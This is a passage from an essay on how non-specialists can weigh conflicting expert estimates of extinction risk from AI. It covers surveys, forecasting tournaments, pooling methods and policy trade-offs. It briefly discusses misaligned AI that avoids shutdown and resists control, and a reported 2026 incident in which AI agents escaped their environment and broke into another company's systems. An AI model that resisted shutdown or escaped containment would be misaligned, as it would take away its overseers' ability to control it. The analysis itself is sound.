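Until then, an outsider can't use near-term accuracy to choose between a person who says 1% and a person who says 50%. The record is more useful for checking the reasons behind a number. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction from AI a 2% chance because she thinks there is a 20% chance of superhuman AI this century and a 10% chance that it would cause extinction if it arrives. Her peers have tended to underestimate AI, which is a reason to raise the 20%. If she raises it to 80%, her estimate of extinction should rise to 8%. The 10% depends on whether people can control such a system, and the forecasts resolved so far give little evidence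 about that.

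## Forming a view on extinction risk from AI

When forecasting records aren't enough to decide whom to believe about extinction risk from AI, an outsider can still ask what each person was estimating, what knowledge the estimate requires, what might have biased it, and whether the people who agree formed their opinions independently.

### The warnings of September 2026

Many people first heard such numbers in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon, who had worked on training AI models at Anthropic and OpenAI, accused the companies of "gambling with our lives". He warned that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future" (quoted in LaBossiere 2026, *Will AI Kill Us All?*). His resignation post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

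Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), publicly supported Coxon but stayed at the company. He said there was a more than 10% chance that AI would kill all humans within ten years, and that Anthropic still had no plan for controlling superintelligence. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind gave at least 10%, which he called "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term.

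Klainerman rejects such forecasts but notes two higher ones. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% but gave no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if governments don't regulate AI and companies don't slow down together.

Alarm had been growing inside the companies. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI firms signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research. Fortune (2026) reported that the researchers worried most about AI designing its own successors faster than people could while also being misaligned. A misaligned system has goals that differ from what its developers intended, perhaps in ways that show only once it has more power.

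Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) give the most pessimistic version of the argument in *The Problem*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. They argue that AI won't stop at human ability, that a far more capable system would very likely pursue goals, that these would very likely be the wrong ones, and that building such a system would be lethally dangerous. They conclude that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, the expected outcome is extinction. A sceptic can doubt any of these steps, and the probability that all of them hold can't be higher than that of the least likely one.

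Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for research behind modern AI, usually puts the risk at 10% to 20%. But Bensinger and colleagues also quote him saying in 2024 that he thought it was more than 50%. He explained that he normally gave the lower figure to take into account the opinions of other people, who thought the risk was lower. Like the engineers inspecting the bridge, he reported both his own impression and his all-things-considered view. Someone who averages Hinton's 10% with a sceptic's 1% counts the sceptics' opinions twice.

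### What each estimate refers to

In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that 1,321 people answered this version of the question, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large figures.

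In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave about a 0.4% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance.

| Who | When | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.4% (median) |
| AI specialists in the same tournament | 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% (median) |
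| 1,321 AI researchers | 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, no date | 5% (median) |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | 25% |
| 59 people at a meeting of AI safety leaders | February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% (median) |
| Evan Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within ten years | Over 10% |
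| Marcus Williams | September 2026 | Extinction within three years without regulation or a slowdown | 70% |
| Geoffrey Irving | October 2026 | Extinction, no date | About 50% |

These numbers are for different events, though headlines put them side by side. Disempowerment includes futures in which people survive but have permanently lost control of the world. "Really, really badly" could include even more outcomes.

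The dates matter as much, because Hubinger's 10% covered ten years and the superforecasters' 0.4% covered almost eighty. We can't tell from his statement what chance he would give extinction by 2100. If he thinks every later decade is equally dangerous, his figure would have to be about 54%. If he thinks the danger will mostly pass once people learn to control such systems, it might be only slightly above 10%.

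Williams's estimate depends on what governments and companies do. Suppose he saw an even chance of a slowdown that would cut the risk from 70% to 20%. His overall estimate would then be 45%, and a newspaper that quoted only the 70% would mislead its readers.

Small changes in wording also affect people's answers. AI Impacts asked another group of researchers how likely it was that humans would fail to control advanced AI and that this failure would cause extinction or disempowerment. Their median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the broader question. The two medians can't both be right, because a failure of control is only one way AI could cause these outcomes. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine. An outsider can therefore learn very little from a difference between 5% and 10% in such surveys.

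### Who has the relevant expertise

Machine-learning researchers know how people build AI systems, which helps them judge what future systems might be able to do. But extinction risk also depends on security, politics and how people respond to early accidents, and most of these researchers have no special training in those subjects. Many of them don't study the most advanced systems. Their forecasts of AI progress have been inconsistent, and they expected progress in mathematics to be far slower than it was.

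Alignment researchers study whether people can control systems more capable than themselves, which is the step in the argument that most needs specialist knowledge. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) describes Hubinger's job as stress-testing Anthropic's alignment work, so he should know its weaknesses better than almost anyone outside the company. That expertise is relevant to his claim that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence, but much less relevant to the claim that a misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone within ten years. People who think the danger is negligible also rarely choose this career, so the field probably overrepresents people who are worried.

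Superforecasters have the best general forecasting records, and they usually start from past rates. Those rates suggest a low risk of extinction, since humanity has survived for some 300,000 years and most predicted catastrophes haven't happened. But forecasters who relied on past rates were wrong about the Millennium Prize Problems, and if superhuman AI also changes the conditions behind those rates, humanity's past survival is weak evidence that it will survive AI.

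The informed sceptics include the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who consider AI a "normal" technology whose effects will spread slowly enough for institutions to adapt. They know the systems well, but judging how quickly institutions will adapt requires expertise outside computer science, just as Hubinger's estimate requires expertise outside alignment.

Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, says none of the people giving high probabilities of extinction from AI are experts in the sense the public assumes. During the COVID-19 pandemic, epidemiologists could study earlier outbreaks, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI, and no field has a record of predicting one. Gold adds that Hubinger graduated only in 2019 and that Coxon had about three years of experience in AI research. He thinks they should explain how things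 could go wrong without attaching a probability.

Gold is right about the missing record. Length of experience seems to matter less, since the systems in question are only a few years old, and seniority didn't help academics predict how hard people would work at pressing keys. His complaint about numbers applies to low ones too, because nobody derived the superforecasters' 0.4% from data on past AI extinctions. If people warned only of "serious risks", as Gold does, listeners couldn't tell whether they meant one chance in a thousand or one in two. A listener should take Hubinger's number as a clear report of his opinion, not as a measured rate like the emergency doctors' 10%.

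Nobody can build a track record of predicting human extinction, because it can happen only once and nobody would be left to score the forecasts. Survival would also be weak evidence about whose forecasts are better. Hubinger gives humanity an almost 90% chance of still being here in 2036, and the superforecasters give it almost 100%, so survival until then would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1.

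### What AI researchers say they worry about

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers in the summer of 2024. They asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities. Of the 3,718 who wrote an answer, 10.6% named malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% job losses. Only 3.4% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues see this as a corrective to the attention extinction gets in public debate.

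The answers are compatible with the 2023 survey because they show what these researchers think about most. Somebody who gives extinction a 5% chance may still worry more about misinformation, which is already spreading. The 3.4% is also a narrow count. Karanam, who did most of the sorting of answers for *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, says the figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group (4.0%) worried about controlling or aligning AI. Others named advanced AI in general (2.0%), unspecified safety problems (1.6%) or human disempowerment (1.0%). With the 3.4%, these come to at most 12%, and perhaps less, since one answer could count in up to three categories. Fears about losing control to AI may therefore have been about as common as fears about malicious use.

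The two research teams have criticised each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues say that AI Impacts treated researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and that the organisation's focus on existential risk shaped its questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made a similar complaint. It cited Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, who declined to take part after reading the questions because he thought they were written from a doomer's point of view.

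AI Impacts replied that 15% of the people it invited had responded, compared with 4% for O'Donovan's survey. O'Donovan and colleagues put their own rate at 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Of the 99,516 people they invited, 7,595 started it (7.6%), 5,318 finished it (5.3%) and 4,260 were included in the analysis (4.3%). AI Impacts did much better by the last measure, but more than five in six of the researchers it invited still didn't answer.

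That leaves a lot of room for bias. According to Scientific American, half of the respondents in 2023 gave a probability of 5% or more. The true share could be a third, if researchers who felt that way were twice as likely to respond as the others. It could also be two thirds, if Dietterich's kind of refusal was rare and worried researchers were busy and half as likely to respond.

Researchers' opinions may also have changed since then. Tech Brew (2025) reported that in O'Donovan's survey, about four in ten disagreed that AI should advance as quickly as possible and 29% agreed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November 2026 that more than half of AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The two results are hard to compare because the questions differ, and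 the researchers who answered may differ too. Support for a slowdown also doesn't show how likely researchers think extinction is, since they could want one because of cyberattacks or lost jobs and think extinction very unlikely.

### Whether sceptics know the arguments

Severin Field surveyed AI experts in 2025 and found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the basic AI safety idea that systems with very different goals would tend to do some of the same things, such as avoid shutdown, because these help with almost any goal. The least worried experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

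This gives a listener some reason to discount a dismissal from someone who hasn't encountered the arguments, which is the same test Gowers applied to himself. But the link may exist because learning the arguments makes people worry, or because people who already worry are more likely to read about them. If learning the arguments caused the worry, well-informed sceptics should be rare, but the Forecasting Research Institute has found plenty.

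Kestin and Soares surveyed an audience before and after it heard the arguments for extinction risk. In March 2026, Soares, who is MIRI's president, gave a short talk at Harvard on why superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, and then discussed objections with Kestin and the audience. Among the 89 people who completed both questionnaires, the median estimate of the risk rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 who had known little about the topic, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them.

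These people had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and were told in the questionnaire to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. So the 70% is weak evidence about the risk. The experiment does show how one persuasive speaker can bring dozens of people to agree with him in an hour. Counting them as separate judges would be the mistake Goldman warned about with a teacher's followers.

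### Laboratories and universities

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself repeatedly. In 18 interviews, researchers worried that automating AI research would make every other danger from AI worse, and in 17 they feared that AI would develop faster than people and institutions could adapt.

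The sample was far from typical. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 25 took part. They found some participants by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion", and others through personal contacts and recommendations. The figure of 20 out of 25 therefore describes people who had already thought about the subject, and doesn't show how many AI researchers share the worry.

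The participants' explanations for their disagreement are more useful. Those in the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One company researcher credited seeing first-hand how fast the systems had improved and how many earlier objections had turned out to be false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where talking about an intelligence explosion can make someone look like a crackpot. Participants also said that believers tend to leave universities for the companies, and that companies have reason to exaggerate their capabilities to investors.

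Each explanation is plausible. If company researchers know about results that academics haven't seen, their opinions deserve more weight. If believers simply moved to the companies, their agreement deserves less weight, like that of the chemists who chose to study an additive because they suspected it was harmful. An outsider can't separate these effects from the interviews alone. The forecasts of the past few years suggest that company researchers did have an advantage in predicting how quickly AI would improve. But neither group has seen any examples that show whether AI would cause human extinction.

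### Interests on both sides

Critics suspected that Hubinger's warning was marketing. Axios noted that he spoke weeks before Anthropic was due to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion, and warning that a product could end the world also advertises its power. LaBossiere suggests another motive, since established companies might welcome regulation that they could afford to comply with but new competitors couldn't.

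These motives explain statements by company leaders better than statements by staff. Hubinger told future investors that Anthropic had no plan for controlling what it was trying to build, which was unlikely to help sell shares. Coxon gave up his job. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the means to slow down the work that pays them. Prominent researchers have also expressed views similar to Hubinger's for years.

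Some people also have reason to play down the danger, such as shareholders in AI companies, who stand to lose from a slowdown, and governments that see AI as a race. People at AI safety charities, on the other hand, depend on donors who think the danger is real. A listener can't simply cancel these interests against one another, but can ask how likely each person would be to say the same thing without believing it. Coxon would not be very likely to, but this shows only that he is sincere.

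People can be sincere and still get their views from the same sources. Hubinger worked at MIRI before he joined Anthropic, Nanda worked at Anthropic before he joined DeepMind, and Christiano and Irving both worked at OpenAI. They have read the same essays and argued with the same people for years, so their four estimates together are much weaker evidence than four separate investigations would be. The superforecasters aren't independent of one another either, because they discussed the questions together during the tournament and tend to start from the same historical base rates.

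### How the method changes the answer

Suppose someone wants a single number anyway and takes one estimate from each of four groups: the superforecasters' 0.4%, the surveyed researchers' 5%, Hubinger's 10% and Irving's 50%. The average is about 16%, but geometric pooling, which takes the geometric mean of the odds, gives about 6.5%:

(0.00402 × 0.0526 × 0.111 × 1)^(1/4) ≈ 0.070, or a probability of 6.5%

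The choice of whom to include matters even more:

| Change | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| All four estimates | 16.4% | 6.5% |
| Leave out Irving | 5.1% | 2.8% |
| Replace Irving's 50% with Williams's 70% | 21.4% | 7.9% |
| Replace the superforecasters' 0.4% with 0.04% | 16.3% | 3.8% |

Leaving out one man's estimate cuts the arithmetic mean by more than two thirds. Making the superforecasters ten times more sceptical barely changes the arithmetic mean but lowers the geometric mean by more than a third.

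The table shows how much the result depends on choices that have nothing to do with AI. None of the results is an estimate of the risk, because the four inputs cover different events over different periods, two come from large groups and two from individuals, and the survey asked researchers about disempowerment as well as extinction. Anyone who reports that experts put the risk at 16%, or at 3%, should explain how they arrived at that figure.

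### When worried and sceptical forecasters debated

In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether people who disagree this much would converge if they talked for long enough, and it published the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). The institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The worried participants were all specialists in the subject, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. For about two months, they read background material, debated, and looked for questions whose answers would change their minds.

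The participants hardly changed their forecasts. At the end, the median worried participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The median sceptic gave a 0.12% chance.

The researchers checked several explanations for this. Ignorance wasn't the main problem, because the participants had spent many hours on the question and could describe the other side's arguments. They also largely agreed that powerful AI was coming, with both groups giving a probability close to 90% that AI would surpass humans at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100. They disagreed about what would happen if it did. Dividing each group's probability of catastrophe by 90% gives a chance of catastrophe, if such AI arrives, of about 22% for the worried group and about 0.13% for the sceptics, a difference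 of more than 150 times.

Predictions about the next few years explained little of the gap between the groups' estimates. One of the best test questions was whether, by 2030, independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The groups expected that learning the answer would narrow their 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

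The groups' forecasts were much closer over the longer run. For the next thousand years, the median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the median worried participant gave 40%. Part of the dispute was therefore about speed. The sceptics thought that the world usually changes slowly, that killing everyone is hard, and that anyone who predicts extinction within decades needs very strong evidence. The worried group thought that creating something more intelligent than ourselves is dangerous by default, so the burden of proof lies with those who expect it to go well.

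The study had only 22 participants, whom the organisers picked because they disagreed, so it can't show how many experts hold each view. Its result still matters for deference. The participants had seen each other's reasons and knew that the others were able and well informed, so by the standard advice to epistemic peers, they should have changed their views a lot. They didn't, so either they didn't consider each other peers on this question, or they trusted their own starting assumptions more than modesty allows.

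Events have since come closer to the test question than many sceptics would have expected. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped their intended environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). No human directed the individual steps, according to *Who Can Say No?*. The incident makes some of the worried group's story less hypothetical, though it isn't the same as an AI copying itself and resisting shutdown. An outsider who thinks such an incident is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't should raise a 5% credence in catastrophe to about 9.5%. A sceptic could reply that hacking by badly supervised software was likely in both worlds, and barely change their estimate.

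### What a non-specialist can responsibly believe

An outsider can treat this like any other dispute in which he can't tell who is the better judge. He could take the two groups' final estimates, 20% and 0.12%, and ask how likely each group is to have the right picture of the world.

| Chance that the worried group is right | Resulting credence in catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 2.1% |
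| 25% | 5.1% |
| 50% | 10.1% |
| 75% | 15.0% |

To stay below 1%, he must be more than 95% sure that the sceptics are right, which seems hard to justify. The sceptics are better general forecasters, but they and their peers have underestimated AI more than the specialists did, and nobody has a track record on the part of the question the two groups disagree about. To go above 15%, he must be at least 75% sure that the worried specialists are right, even though they chose their field partly because they were worried.

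A credence between about 2% and 15% therefore seems reasonable for somebody with no special knowledge. The range comes mostly from the worried group's 20%, because a weighted average of a high and a low number depends mostly on the high one. If the worried group's figure were 5%, giving the two groups equal weight would yield only 2.6%. Somebody who has studied the arguments closely might justifiably end up outside the range, though they should first ask whether informed people on the other side already have an answer to their main reason.

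Near-certainty in either direction is much harder to defend. Saying there is no risk at all requires more confidence than the median superforecaster has. Someone who thinks extinction is almost inevitable is more confident than Hubinger, Nanda or Hinton, and so would need evidence or arguments that these three lack or have misread. MIRI's researchers think they have such an argument, but they have had many years to persuade the other specialists, most of whom still give far lower probabilities. Some of those specialists have recently moved towards MIRI's view, which is better evidence for it than MIRI's own confidence.

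An outsider should also expect to revise his estimate. If optimistic alignment researchers become alarmed after seeing new results, or worried ones relax, he will learn more from that than from another survey of the same opinions. He should say what his number covers, too. For example, "about 5% that AI causes extinction or something equally permanent by 2100, mostly because I can't tell which experts to believe" makes it clear that the number isn't a measurement.

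### From a probability to a decision

Two people who both give extinction a 5% chance can still disagree about what to do, because the decision also depends on other facts and on values.

Whether to support a policy also depends on whether it would work. The Trump administration has argued that America can't pause because China won't. If that is right, an American slowdown might leave the risk unchanged or increase it, so even someone who fears extinction could oppose it. Alignment researchers have no special knowledge of what the Chinese government would do. *Pacing the Frontier* avoids part of this problem by calling for an international effort and the tools needed for a slowdown, rather than asking one country to stop.

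People's values affect how they weigh the benefits of advanced AI against the danger. Suppose an international slowdown would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth and delay AI's benefits by a year. In a world of 8.3 billion people, someone who puts the risk at 5% would expect the slowdown to save about 41 million lives on average, compared with about 3 million for someone who puts it at 0.4%. About 60 million people die every year, so if AI could prevent one in twenty of those deaths, a year's delay would mean about 3 million more deaths. The slowdown would therefore roughly break even at a 0.4% risk and be easily worth it at 5%.

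That comparison counts only people alive today. Extinction would also prevent future generations from existing, and philosophers disagree about how much that matters. Someone who gives those generations great weight would accept the slowdown even at 0.4%. Someone else may think it wrong to impose even a small chance of death on billions of people who never agreed to it, whatever the expected benefits. Almost nobody would board a plane with a one-in-ten chance of disaster, as Axios pointed out, and most people can't opt out of AI the way a passenger can refuse to board.

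Hubinger can tell the public what he thinks might go wrong, and a superforecaster can explain why predictions of doom usually fail. Neither has special authority on how much risk is acceptable. On that question, a non-specialist is in the same position as Fileva's patient Ana deciding about chemotherapy, except that people have to make this decision together.
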